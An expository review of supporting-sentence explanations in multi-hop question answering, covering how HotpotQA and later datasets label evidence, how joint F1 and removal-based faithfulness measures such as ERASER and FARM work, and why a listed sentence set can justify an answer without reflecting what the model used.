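# Supporting-fact predictions as explanations in multi-hop question answering

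## What supporting sentences are and two ways they could explain an answer

Multi-hop question answering is a natural language processing task in which a system receives a question and some text and must combine facts from two or more passages to find the answer. Many systems also return a list of sentences meant to support the answer. Researchers call these sentences supporting facts and commonly present them as an explanation of the answer.

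*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) made the list of supporting sentences a standard part of the task. Crowd workers wrote the dataset's roughly 113,000 questions from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and marked the sentences that determine each answer. These markings are called "gold" because they are treated as correct when a system is scored.

*A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) formally defines a question as multi-hop if some set of k passages, with k greater than 1, together entails the answer. Each step of reasoning from one passage to the next, or from the last passage to the answer, is a hop. This definition also includes questions that a single passage can answer, because that passage and any second one together still entail the answer.

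### The Malfunkshun question

Yang and colleagues illustrate their dataset with a question about two American rock bands. It asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The answer is Malfunkshun. The system gets two paragraphs with eight numbered sentences. Sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 are the gold supporting facts.

| No. | Paragraph | Content, in brief | Gold |
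| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Return to Olympus | This is the only album by the rock band Malfunkshun | yes |
| 2 | Return to Olympus | It came out after the band split and its lead singer, Andrew Wood (later of Mother Love Bone), died in 1990 | yes |
| 3 | Return to Olympus | Stone Gossard of Pearl Jam compiled the songs and issued them on his label | no |
| 4 | Mother Love Bone | Mother Love Bone was a rock band formed in Seattle in 1987 | yes |
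| 5 | Mother Love Bone | It was active until 1990 | no |
| 6 | Mother Love Bone | Its frontman, Andrew Wood, helped take it to the top of the Seattle scene | yes |
| 7 | Mother Love Bone | Wood died days before the planned release of its first album, "Apple" | yes |
| 8 | Mother Love Bone | The album came out a few months later | no |

A person would probably start at sentence 7, which connects "Apple" with the death of someone named Wood. Sentence 6 gives his full name, Andrew Wood. He is the bridge entity, the intermediate person, place or thing that links the first fact to the second, and his name does not appear in the question. Knowing his name, the person can go to sentence 2, which identifies Wood as the lead singer of "the band", and then to sentence 1, which gives the band's name. Sentence 4 contributes the least, since it mainly establishes which group "the group" and "the band"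 refer to in the sentences after it.

Some HotpotQA questions ask for a comparison, such as whether two bands come from the same country. These questions have no bridge entity, and each of the two facts can be found without the other.

People can disagree about what counts as needed, even in this showcase example. Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui (2019), in *R4C*, reuse it to argue that a supporting sentence often contains more than the reasoning requires. Sentence 1 states that Return to Olympus is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, and in their view only the second fact matters. That seems a little strict, since without the first fact nobody could tell which band Wood sang for in sentence 2. But their general point holds, because marking a whole sentence does not show which part of it the reasoning used.

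### How the list is scored

HotpotQA scores both the answer and the list with two measures that it took over from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension dataset. Exact match is 1 if the prediction is identical to the gold version and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit. Precision (P) is the share of what the system predicted that is gold, recall (R) is the share of the gold material that the system predicted, and

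F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For answers the units are words, leaving out punctuation and articles. For supporting facts they are sentences. Suppose a system lists sentences 1, 2 and 7. All three are gold, so precision is 1. It found three of the five gold sentences, so recall is 0.6, and F1 is 0.75. Exact match is 0. (HotpotQA also has a joint score that covers answer and sentences at once.)

Yang and colleagues treat this comparison with the gold list as a test of how explainable a system is. They want systems to output the facts "necessary to arrive at the answer", but it is unclear whether the facts must be necessary for a person or for the system. A person reading the two paragraphs needs sentence 7 to find out who died before "Apple" came out. The system may not have needed sentence 7 to reach its answer, even if the sentences it outputs match the gold list.

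### Confirming an answer and reporting what produced it

"Explainable" can mean that a person can confirm the answer from the listed sentences, which we can call justification. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, call the same relation corroborative attribution. On their account, a source corroborates a piece of output if it contains the same words, or if the output is a fair paraphrase of it or follows from it. None of these tests involves the system, and they point out that the same sources would still corroborate the output if a different model gave it.

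"Explainable" can also mean that the system relied on the listed sentences to reach its answer. This property is called faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The matching term from Worledge and colleagues is contributive attribution. They defined it for training data, where a document contributes to an output to the extent that a model trained without it would behave differently. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, applied the idea to the sentences in a model's input and asked which of them caused the model to generate a statement.

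The Malfunkshun question shows how a list can justify an answer without being faithful. Suppose a system answers "Malfunkshun" and lists sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7, for a supporting-fact F1 of 1. A reader can confirm the answer from those sentences, but the system may never have used the second paragraph. Sentence 2 already mentions a singer who died and was "later of Mother Love Bone", and the question contains "former band", "Mother Love Bone" and "died". The system could match those phrases and reach the band in sentence 1 without finding out who died before "Apple".

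A large language model can also answer from a fact it learned in training. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for Germany's capital, answers "Berlin" and cites a document stating that Berlin is the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and looked for a document that supported it. The output is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which one happened.

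A cruder system might answer every question with the first band name in the text. It would also answer "Malfunkshun", and it would list only sentence 1 as support. That list accurately reports what the system used, but it doesn't justify the answer, because sentence 1 mentions neither Wood nor Mother Love Bone. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2, so its supporting-fact F1 is about 0.33. On this question, the inaccurate report scores three times as high as the accurate one on HotpotQA's measure.

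The two kinds of explanation also differ when an answer is wrong. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that misreads a fact in its input and generates a false statement. A search for corroborating sources might find nothing, since nothing in the text supports the statement. A search for causes would find the misread fact, which someone repairing the system would want to see.

Researchers do not all define faithfulness the same way. Wallat and colleagues require a faithful citation to support the statement as well as influence it, which would rule out the crude system's list by definition. Jacovi and Goldberg do not require support. Their definition is more useful here because it allows an explanation of a mistake to be faithful.

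Jacovi and Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Plausibility is close to justification but weaker, since a list can convince a hurried person without establishing anything. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

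### What a faithful list would require

If a list of sentences faithfully explains how a system reached its answer, the sentences should be enough for the system to give that answer, the answer should depend on them, and the list should not omit anything else that mattered.

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these requirements into measurements. ERASER is a collection of seven language datasets in which people have marked the words or sentences that support each label. Let m(x) be the probability a model gives to its own prediction when it has the full input x, and let r be the part of the input offered as the explanation. Then

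sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

A sufficiency score near zero is good because it means the model is about as confident with the explanation alone as with the full input. Comprehensiveness should be high, which means that the model's confidence drops sharply when the explanation is removed. DeYoung and colleagues wrote these formulas for classification, but the formulas also apply to question answering if m is the probability of the system's original answer.

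The two numbers have to be read together, and even then they don't capture everything. The example below uses invented probabilities for four systems that all answer "Malfunkshun".

| System | Full text | Listed sentences only | Listed sentences removed | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses all five gold sentences and lists them | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
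| Learned the answer in training, lists the five | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Uses 1 and 2, lists only 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Uses 1 and 2, lists the five | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.75 |

The system that learned the answer in training does very well on sufficiency, so only the removal test reveals the problem. The system that lists sentence 1 alone does well on removal, because the band has no name without that sentence, and only the sufficiency test shows that its list is incomplete. The last system took the shortcut through the first paragraph and listed three sentences that played no part, yet it scores as well as the system that used all five. Neither formula penalizes this padding, and a system that listed the entire text would automatically get a perfect sufficiency score. To catch padding, an experimenter would have to remove sentences 4, 6 and 7 separately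 and see whether anything changes.

Removing sentences one at a time can also mislead when sentences are redundant. The name Andrew Wood is in both sentence 2 and sentence 6, so a system might use both and still lose little when either is removed. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, describe the same problem for knowledge stored in a model's weights. A passage that supports the answer can score near zero because the model could have answered without it. Their measure of sufficiency therefore counts only the improvement over what the model gets right with no text, as a fraction of the improvement that the full text brings. This fraction is undefined when the model answers equally well without the text, because the denominator is then zero.

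Trinh and colleagues also count correct answers, whereas DeYoung and colleagues track whatever the model predicted. Jacovi and Goldberg would object to counting correct answers, because they hold that a test of faithfulness should not use human-provided gold labels. They argue that the test should work just as well on a model's errors, and that gold labels bring in people's ideas of what the model should have done. They also rule out human judgement of the explanation, because anyone who could tell by looking whether it matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, and call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, with some methods faithful enough for some tasks or inputs.

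Results from ERASER suggest that an explanation can agree better with human markings and still be worse at identifying the words that affect a model's confidence. One of its datasets, MultiRC, has questions that draw on several sentences of a passage. DeYoung and colleagues took a single trained model and ranked the words of each input by importance in different ways. One ranking used attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to the model's later computation. Another used LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the system's outputs on altered copies of the input. The attention ranking agreed slightly better with the human markings, at 0.244 against 0.208 (area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest cut the model's confidence by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.036 for attention's top words and 0.029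 for words ranked at random. Supporting-fact F1 also measures agreement with human markings.

### What a list leaves out

Even a list that passes all of these tests does not show how the system combined the sentences. Mavi and colleagues define a reasoning chain as an ordered sequence in which each item leads to the next and the last leads to the answer. HotpotQA's supporting facts are an unordered set with no links between them. The list would be sentences 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 whether the system went from "Apple" to Wood and from Wood to Malfunkshun, or started with singers who had left another band for Mother Love Bone and then checked which of them had died.

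To supply the missing part, Inoue and colleagues collected derivations for 4,588 HotpotQA questions. A derivation is a short set of statements of the form "entity, relation, entity", some of which may not be written out in any sentence. In the Malfunkshun example, readers infer without noticing that Andrew Wood was a member of Mother Love Bone. The researchers then tested how much of a derivation can be extracted from the gold supporting sentences. Scored against the human derivations, a program that extracted every relation it could find had an F1 of 16.5 out of 100, and one that extracted only the core statement of each sentence had 55.4. Derivations newly written by qualified workers for 100 questions scored 75.6. Some of that gap is probably due to wording, since the scoring compares strings of letters, but much of it reflects the programs including irrelevant relations and missing the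 unstated ones.

A derivation shows more than a list of supporting sentences, but it can be unfaithful in the same way. To check quality, Inoue and colleagues asked three workers per derivation whether they could answer the question from it alone, and for 95.2% of the derivations the majority said yes. This is good evidence that the derivations justify the answers, but a system could learn to write equally good derivations and still get its answers by matching phrases in sentence 2.

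## How HotpotQA's supporting sentences were collected and scored

In pilot studies, Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers arbitrary sets of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions about them. This worked badly because most sets had too little in common to allow a meaningful question that needed every paragraph. The researchers therefore designed a procedure for finding pairs of related paragraphs. Several features of the supporting-fact labels, including some of their weaknesses, result from that procedure.

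### From hyperlinks to a labelled question

The researchers took a copy of English Wikipedia from October 2017 and extracted the hyperlinks in the first paragraph of every article. They chose first paragraphs because these contain much of the information that people might ask about. They built a directed graph from the links, with an edge from article a to article b if the first paragraph of a links to b. A link usually means the two subjects are related.

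In such a pair, the subject of b can serve as the bridge entity, but some subjects work poorly. Many articles link to countries without having much in common with them, and crowd workers have trouble asking about highly technical subjects such as the IPv4 internet protocol. The researchers therefore restricted the bridge entities to pages from 591 hand-curated categories, checking sample pairs to see whether a multi-hop question was possible.

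For comparison questions, the researchers compiled 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and drew each pair of entries from the same list. They had workers phrase some of the comparisons as yes/no questions because other phrasings can be answered from one article. For example, a reader can tell from the Iron Maiden article alone whether Iron Maiden or AC/DC is from the UK, but needs both articles to tell whether the two bands are from the same country.

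For each question, the program had a 0.75 probability of drawing a random bridge entity and a random article that linked to it. Otherwise it drew one of the 42 lists, favouring longer ones, and two entries from that list. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then wrote a question about the two paragraphs and marked the sentences that determine the answer. Yang and colleagues paid one bonus to the workers who produced the most examples and another based on the number of examples per hour. Neither bonus depended on how carefully a worker had marked the sentences.

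This produced 112,779 valid examples, which the researchers sorted by difficulty. They read a few questions from each of the most productive workers, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If nearly all of a worker's sampled questions needed only one paragraph to answer, they put all of that worker's questions into an "easy" training set, which totaled 18,089 questions. They then trained a question-answering model and added the 56,814 questions it answered correctly with high confidence to the training data. Of the remaining questions, which they considered hard, 15,661 went into the training data, 7,405 into the development set, on which papers usually report results, and 7,405 into each of two test sets. Development-set scores therefore measure performance on questions that a good 2018 model could not answer confidently.

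For the distractor setting, Yang and colleagues used each question as a search query and retrieved eight more Wikipedia paragraphs. They searched with tf-idf, which favours texts that share words with the query and gives more weight to rare words. They shuffled these eight distractors together with the two gold paragraphs, so a system normally gets ten. Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, a multilingual version of the dataset, audited the development set and found 60 questions with only two to nine paragraphs. In the harder "full wiki" setting, a system has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

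### What a label records

Each supporting fact in the data is an article title and a sentence number. In *A Simple Approach to Jointly Rank Passages and Select Relevant Sentences*, Luo, Chen and Baral (2021) give an example in which the question is when the manager who recruited David Beckham was in charge of Manchester United, and the answer is from 1986 to 2013. The supporting facts are the third and fourth sentences of an article on the club's 1995–96 season and the first sentence of the article on Alex Ferguson. The third sentence of the season article names Ferguson, and the fourth adds that "he" had brought in young players, including Beckham. The sentence from the Ferguson article gives the years.

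This label means that one worker, who had just written the question, thought these three sentences determined the answer. Like the Malfunkshun list, it leaves out the order of the reasoning and the links between the facts, so it doesn't show that Ferguson connects the two articles.

The label also leaves out any equally good evidence in the distractor paragraphs. The worker had only the two original paragraphs, because the distractors came from a later search that used the finished question. Such a search tends to find paragraphs on the same subject, and one of them might well repeat a fact that the question depends on. If a distractor also gives the years in which Ferguson managed United, a system that names this sentence instead of the marked one loses both precision and recall, even though a person could confirm the answer equally well from either.

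Yang and colleagues are not quite consistent about what they asked workers to mark. They describe it once as the sentences that determine the answer and elsewhere as the facts that workers "use to answer the question". People can use a sentence without strictly needing it, which may be why sentence 4 of the Malfunkshun example, on where and when Mother Love Bone formed, was marked as a supporting fact. Under either description, the label reflects a person's judgment, made before any system had read the question.

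### How far people agree on the sentences

Yang and colleagues checked 100 questions from the development and test sets by hand. They judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs and that 2% had no answer in the text. Later experiments with models suggest that far more can be answered without connecting the paragraphs. Yang and colleagues report a much smaller check of the sentence labels, in which the workers' sentences matched exactly in all five examples printed in their table of reasoning types.

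Yang and colleagues' study of human performance is a better test of the labels. They drew 1,000 questions from the development and test sets and had at least three new workers answer each one and mark its supporting facts. They treated the original worker's response as a system's prediction and scored it against whichever new response gave the highest F1. They also computed an upper bound by scoring each worker in turn against all the others and keeping the best result for each question. The figures below are percentages.

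| Comparison | Answer, exact match | Answer F1 | Supporting facts, exact match | Supporting-fact F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original worker against new workers | 83.60 | 91.40 | 61.50 | 90.04 |
| Upper bound | 96.80 | 98.77 | 87.40 | 97.56 |

People agreed on the exact set of sentences much less often than on the exact answer, and Yang and colleagues suggest that choosing sentences may be more subjective. In the upper bound, no two workers marked the same set of sentences on 12.6% of the questions, while no two gave the same answer on only 3.2%. The original worker matched the new ones on both answer and sentences for 52.30% of the questions. Even when the answers were identical, the sentences differed more than a third of the time.

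Most of these disagreements must have been small, since F1 still averaged about 90 overall and works out to about 74 on the questions without an exact match. If the reference contains two sentences, leaving one out gives an F1 of 67 and adding an extra one gives 80, so the typical disagreement was over a single sentence. A difference of a few points in supporting-fact F1 between two good systems could therefore reflect little more than which worker wrote the label.

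A system can match people on supporting-fact F1 without answering as well as they do. Given only the two gold paragraphs, Yang and colleagues' baseline model reached a supporting-fact F1 of 90.41, about the same as the original workers. Its answer F1 was 74.67, compared with 91.40 for the workers.

The labels follow a pattern that makes them partly predictable, too. Luo and colleagues found that 70.4% of the training questions have exactly two supporting facts and that 60.0% of supporting facts are the first sentence of their passage. This is hardly surprising in a dataset made from the opening paragraphs of encyclopedia articles, where the first sentence normally says what the subject is. (With its five supporting facts, the Malfunkshun question is unusual. By the count of Barati and colleagues, the development set has 18,005 supporting facts, or about 2.4 per question.)

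Luo and colleagues tested how well sentence position alone predicts the supporting facts. They trained a model to pick the two most relevant passages and always predicted the first sentence of each as a supporting fact. On the development set, this scored a supporting-fact F1 of 60.20 and an exact match of 27.30. Yang and colleagues' baseline, which was trained on the sentence labels, scored 66.66 and 21.95 on the same set, so the first-sentence rule beat it on exact match. Luo and colleagues' main system, which judges passages and sentences together, did far better than either, at 85.82 and 59.17. The labels clearly contain much more than sentence position, but a supporting-fact F1 of 60 is unimpressive because the first-sentence rule can reach it.

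In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) found the sentence labels "too noisy" for their purpose and used the paragraph labels instead. They wanted to remove some of the supporting facts from the text provided with a question and label the remainder as insufficient for answering it. This only works if the labels cover all the evidence, since an unmarked sentence could still supply the missing fact. They mention the noise in a footnote and give no error rate, so it is hard to say how bad it was.

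Outright errors in the data seem to be rare. Barati and colleagues found a development question whose label points to sentence 902 of a paragraph with far fewer sentences. The second version of their translated dataset is missing 50 of 23,066 questions because of errors like this in HotpotQA itself. Disagreement about which sentences a question needs is probably a much larger source of noise.

### The joint score

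HotpotQA's joint F1 combines the answer and the sentences in one number. For each question, the scoring program multiplies the two precisions and the two recalls,

P(joint) = P(answer) × P(sentences)

R(joint) = R(answer) × R(sentences),

and then computes F1 from the products in the usual way:

joint F1 = 2 × P(joint) × R(joint) / (P(joint) + R(joint)).

The program averages the result over all questions. It also computes a joint exact match, which is 1 only if both the answer and the set of supporting sentences are exactly right.

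Suppose a system answers the Malfunkshun question correctly and names sentences 2, 4, 6 and 7. The answer has a precision and recall of 1. The sentences also have a precision of 1, because all four are gold, but their recall is 0.8, because there are five gold sentences. Joint F1 is therefore 2 × 1 × 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.89. But the list omits sentence 1, the only one that contains the answer. A reader can learn from the other four that Andrew Wood sang for a band that had broken up, but not the band's name.

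The table compares this list with some others that a system might give along with the correct answer.

| Sentences named | Precision | Recall | Joint F1 | Can a reader confirm "Malfunkshun"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2, 4, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | No, because nothing names the band |
| 1, 2, 6, 7 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | Yes |
| 1, 2, 7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Yes, taking "Wood" in sentence 7 to be Andrew Wood |
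| 1 to 8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.77 | Yes |

All gold sentences count equally, so omitting the sentence with the answer lowers the score no more than omitting the one about Seattle. A person can confirm the answer from sentences 1, 2 and 7, but they score lower than the list from which the answer can't be confirmed. Joint F1 is therefore an imperfect measure of justification, regardless of what the system used to reach its answer.

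Suppose the system gives a partly correct answer, "the rock band Malfunkshun", and again names sentences 2, 4, 6 and 7. The official scoring, which *Bactrainus* (2025) sets out in full, ignores "the". One of the three remaining words is correct, so answer precision is 1/3, answer recall is 1 and answer F1 is 0.5. Joint precision is 1/3 and joint recall is 0.8, which give a joint F1 of about 0.47. Multiplying answer F1 by supporting-fact F1 would give about 0.44, and Barati and colleagues warn against confusing the two calculations.

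Joint F1 multiplies the results of two comparisons, one between the predicted and gold answers and one between the predicted and gold supporting sentences. It does not measure any connection between the answer and the sentences. Two programs that share no information, one finding the answer and the other marking the sentences, could together score 1 on every question.

### What later datasets added

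To get more than a list of supporting sentences, researchers have tried writing out the individual facts, taking them from a database, or building the questions from smaller ones.

Inoue and colleagues took the first approach with the derivations in *R4C*. One example asks how many people can be seated in the home arena of the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team. The relevant sentence gives the arena's capacity as 4,000, with 3,677 seated, so marking the whole sentence would not show which number answers the question. The derivation has three steps: the team plays in the Androscoggin Bank Colisee, the Colisee is an arena, and it has a seating capacity of 3,677. The repeated name also shows how the steps connect.

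The researchers used a qualification test to select 45 of 256 workers. For each question, three of the 45 wrote derivations, and a system's derivation is scored against whichever of the three it matches best. The F1 of 75.6 mentioned earlier for newly written human derivations was measured against all three references. It fell to 73.2 with two references and 69.0 with one. Good explanations evidently differ from one another, so scoring against a single reference, which is all HotpotQA has for each question, counts some of that variety as error.

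Spelling out the facts also introduces some inaccuracies. In another R4C example, the source says the director Adriana Trigiani is "based in" Greenwich Village, but the worker wrote that she "is from" there. Such errors seem uncommon, since two experts agreed that 48 of 50 sampled steps followed from their source sentences.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated questions automatically instead of using crowd workers. They made the 192,606 questions in their dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, by filling templates with facts from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples of subject, property and object. One question asks for the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. Its supporting facts are two sentences about the parents of the 7th and 6th Earls. The dataset also gives two evidence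 triples, which state that the 7th Earl's father was the 6th Earl and that the 6th Earl's father was the 5th. The 6th Earl is the object of the first triple and the subject of the second, which makes the path from question to answer explicit.

For each triple, the program that labels sentences in this dataset marks the first sentence in the subject's article that mentions the object. It doesn't check whether the sentence states the relation. For example, Wikidata lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse, but the first sentence in her article to mention him only calls her the head of the Hrant Dink Foundation. Ho and colleagues filtered out many such cases and then examined 100 of the remaining questions. Eight still had a mismatch between text and triple. In those cases, predicted sentences that match the gold sentences perfectly may still not justify the answer.

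Ho and colleagues extended the joint score to cover the triples as well, by multiplying three precisions together and three recalls together, instead of two of each. Producing the triples proved much harder than marking the sentences. On the test set, their baseline system had an F1 of 65.26 for supporting facts and 14.94 for triples. Graduate students who tried 100 of the questions averaged 92.63 for supporting facts and 75.63 for triples. Ho and colleagues attribute much of the human shortfall on triples to people and places that have several names, only one of which appears in the gold triples. These name variants can't account for the much larger gap between the system and the students.

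Ho and colleagues claim that their triples provide a justification and also an "introspective" explanation, meaning one that shows how a decision is made. The second claim seems to be a mistake about what the annotation contains, because the triples were in Wikidata before any system saw the question. As with R4C's derivations, a system could output the correct triples and still have found the answer in some other way. The task description has the same problem, because systems are supposed to return the sentences that "a model used" but are scored against a gold list produced by the string-matching rule.

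In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built multi-hop questions by joining existing single-hop ones. They could join two questions if the answer to the first was a named entity mentioned in the second. One example is what currency people use where Billy Giles died. It breaks down into where he died (Belfast), which part of the UK Belfast is in (Northern Ireland) and what the currency is there (the pound sterling). The dataset has about 25,000 questions with two to four hops. Each comes with its component questions, their answers and a 20-paragraph text that includes a supporting paragraph for every hop.

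The researchers also tried to ensure that each step depended on the one before. They deleted the earlier answer from the later question, leaving something like "What is the unit of currency in ___?", and gave it to trained models along with the supporting paragraph and nine distractors. The researchers discarded the pair if the models still did well. Only 26.5% of the later questions survived. When the researchers repeated the test on the finished validation set, with models trained on the new data, 79.0% passed, a large improvement that still left about a fifth below the filter's standard.

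MuSiQue labels whole paragraphs and has no sentence-level supporting facts, as *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) points out. People agree fairly easily on paragraphs. In a check of 125 questions, the majority choice of three workers had an F1 of 93.9 against the gold paragraphs, compared with 78.0 for the answers. But a paragraph label leaves a reader with more text to search and doesn't show which sentence was needed.

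The intermediate answers make up for some of this. To create unanswerable versions of their questions, Trivedi and colleagues picked one of the component questions and made sure its answer appeared nowhere in the text. This is safer than removing the marked paragraphs, since annotators may have missed other paragraphs with the same information. Intermediate answers also let researchers check a system more directly. They can ask it where Billy Giles died and see whether it answers Belfast, but they couldn't score that answer with only a list of supporting sentences.

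## Removing the named sentences from a two-output reader

Removal tests can help show whether a system used the sentences it lists. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, ran one on the original HotpotQA system and an improved version, both of which produce the answer and the list as separate outputs. With the original system, 37.5% of the answers stayed the same after the researchers deleted up to four of the listed sentences.

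### How the original reader works

Yang and colleagues published HotpotQA with a reader, a system that takes a question and some paragraphs and produces an answer. It first turns each word into a vector. Recurrent layers, which go through the text in order, adjust each vector to reflect the surrounding words. Attention layers then compare the question with the text and the text with itself, which lets information pass between distant words. After these layers, the vector for "Malfunkshun" in sentence 1 can contain information from sentence 7.

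The reader produces both outputs from these shared layers. For the answer, a classifier chooses between "yes", "no" and a stretch of text, and if it chooses text, the reader picks the most probable stretch. For the list, the reader joins the vectors at the first and last positions of each sentence, and a second classifier estimates the probability that the sentence is a supporting fact, making a separate yes/no decision for each one.

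In training, each output has a loss, a number that measures how far it is from the human label. The training procedure minimizes the sum:

total loss = answer loss + supporting-fact loss.

Neither loss term compares the two outputs. The reader can lower the answer loss by finding the right words in any way, including through a shortcut, and it can lower the other loss by learning which sentences crowd workers tend to mark. Nothing restricts the answer to the selected sentences. Deleting the sentence classifier after training would not change the reader's answers. Yang and colleagues mention that they could have built a pipeline, but they preferred a single model because it was easier to tune and faster to train.

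In the distractor setting, this reader had an answer F1 of 58.28 on the development set, a supporting-fact F1 of 66.66 and a joint F1 of 40.86. It got the answer exactly right on 44.44% of the questions, the list of supporting sentences on 21.95%, and both on 11.56%. Comparing these success rates can't show whether the answer depended on the sentences. If the two outputs were independent, both would be right on about 9.8% of the questions, which is close to the actual rate. But the same calculation for the crowd workers gives 51.4%, also close to their actual 52.30%, and they presumably did use the sentences they marked.

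### What training on the sentences does for the answers

Yang and colleagues also trained the reader without the supporting-fact loss, and its answer F1 fell to 56.19. They took the drop of about two points as evidence that the supporting facts are useful, and the facts do help, at least in training. But the drop does not show that the reader answers better because it bases its answers on the sentences it selects.

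Training on sentence labels can improve a reader's answers even if the reader doesn't rely on the sentences it names, because the labels also train the layers that both outputs share. If those layers learn to detect signs that a sentence is relevant, the answer output receives better vectors, whichever sentences the classifier selects for a new question. The improvement shows that the labels helped during training, but faithfulness depends on which text the trained reader used for a particular answer.

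In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained BigBird, a newer language model that can handle long texts, with and without the sentence labels. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the labels raised answer F1 from 77.87 to 78.65. On the 4,588 HotpotQA questions that have R4C derivations, with 917 held out for testing, they raised it from 66.43 to 69.03.

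The researchers then inserted one or two extra sentences into every paragraph, in four different ways on each dataset, to disrupt any model that had learned to rely on a sentence's position. In seven of the eight comparisons, the model trained on sentence labels lost less exact match than the one trained on answers alone. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, adding an unrelated sentence lowered exact match by 11.00% for the model trained on sentence labels and 13.40% for the other. Training on the labels does seem to reduce reliance on sentence position.

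The results were worse when Ho and colleagues changed the questions. They replaced some multi-hop questions with one of their steps, such as "Who is the father of Joan of Valois?", and reversed comparisons, for example by asking who was born later instead of who was born first. A model that reached its original answers through the supporting facts should handle these changes fairly well. On the changed 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, the model trained only on answers had an F1 of 46.07, and the model also trained on supporting sentences had 43.64. On HotpotQA, sentence training raised F1 slightly on 659 automatically changed questions, from 51.23 to 52.50, but lowered it from 46.69 to 43.86 on the 134 that people had checked.

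The model trained on sentences had a supporting-fact F1 of 92.38 on the ordinary 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. It picked out the right sentences nearly all the time but still did badly when asked about one of the facts in them. This is evidence against the idea that learning to name the sentences teaches a model to reason through them. It doesn't prove that the model ignored the sentences, since a model trained on long questions may do badly on short ones because they look different.

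Another of their models also produced 2WikiMultiHopQA's evidence triples. On the changed questions, it got the triples right 6,450 times, but its answer was right in only 37.5% of those cases. Their counts imply that its answer was right in 30.7% of the remaining cases, so a correct answer was only a little more likely when the explanation was correct.

### Silent and unused facts

Schuff, Adel and Vu started by reading the outputs of the original HotpotQA reader and of a stronger version that Qi and colleagues built in 2019. They noticed that a reader sometimes used a sentence without listing it, which they call a silent fact, and sometimes listed a sentence that had nothing to do with its answer, which they call an unused fact.

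One of their examples has both faults, and Schuff, Adel and colleagues return to it in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022). The reader was asked for the area of the desert that surrounds Ghanzi, a town in Botswana, and correctly answered 900,000 square kilometres. It listed the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari Desert and an irrelevant one about Ghanzi's size, but omitted the one that gives the Kalahari's area. HotpotQA's measures give this output an answer F1 of 1 and a supporting-fact F1 of 0.5, although nobody could confirm the answer from the listed sentences.

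The evidence is stronger for missing sentences than for unused ones. If a reader copies its answer from the text and the only sentence containing that answer is missing from the list, the list is incomplete. Calling a sentence unused is more of a guess. The sentence about the size of Ghanzi looks irrelevant to a person, but it may still have affected the reader's choice of answer, and finding out requires an experiment.

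### The fact-removal score

Schuff and colleagues want a list to contain everything the model used to reach its answer and nothing else. They apply this to wrong answers too, because a list that accurately explains a mistake can help a user notice it. Their fact-removal score, FARM, tests the requirement without using any gold labels. An experimenter

1. runs the reader on the full text and records its answer and list,
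2. deletes up to k of the listed sentences, starting with the one the reader rated most relevant, and runs it again,
3. restores the text, deletes up to k unlisted sentences instead, and runs it a third time.

Let c_rel(k) be the share of questions on which the answer changes after the listed sentences are gone, and c_irr(k) the share on which it changes after the unlisted ones are gone. Then

FARM(k) = c_rel(k) / (1 + c_irr(k)).

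Deleting up to four listed sentences changed 77.06% of the answers from the reader by Qi and colleagues, and deleting up to four unlisted sentences changed 16.39%. Its FARM(4) is therefore 0.7706 / 1.1639, or 66.2%. The original HotpotQA reader did worse on both counts, at 62.50% and 24.81%, and its FARM(4) is 50.1%.

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, earlier removal tests erased either the most relevant parts of an input, expecting the output to change, or the least relevant parts, expecting it to stay the same. FARM combines the two. It resembles DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness measure, but it counts changed answers instead of measuring lost confidence. It has no counterpart to their sufficiency measure, because the experimenter never gives the reader the listed sentences alone.

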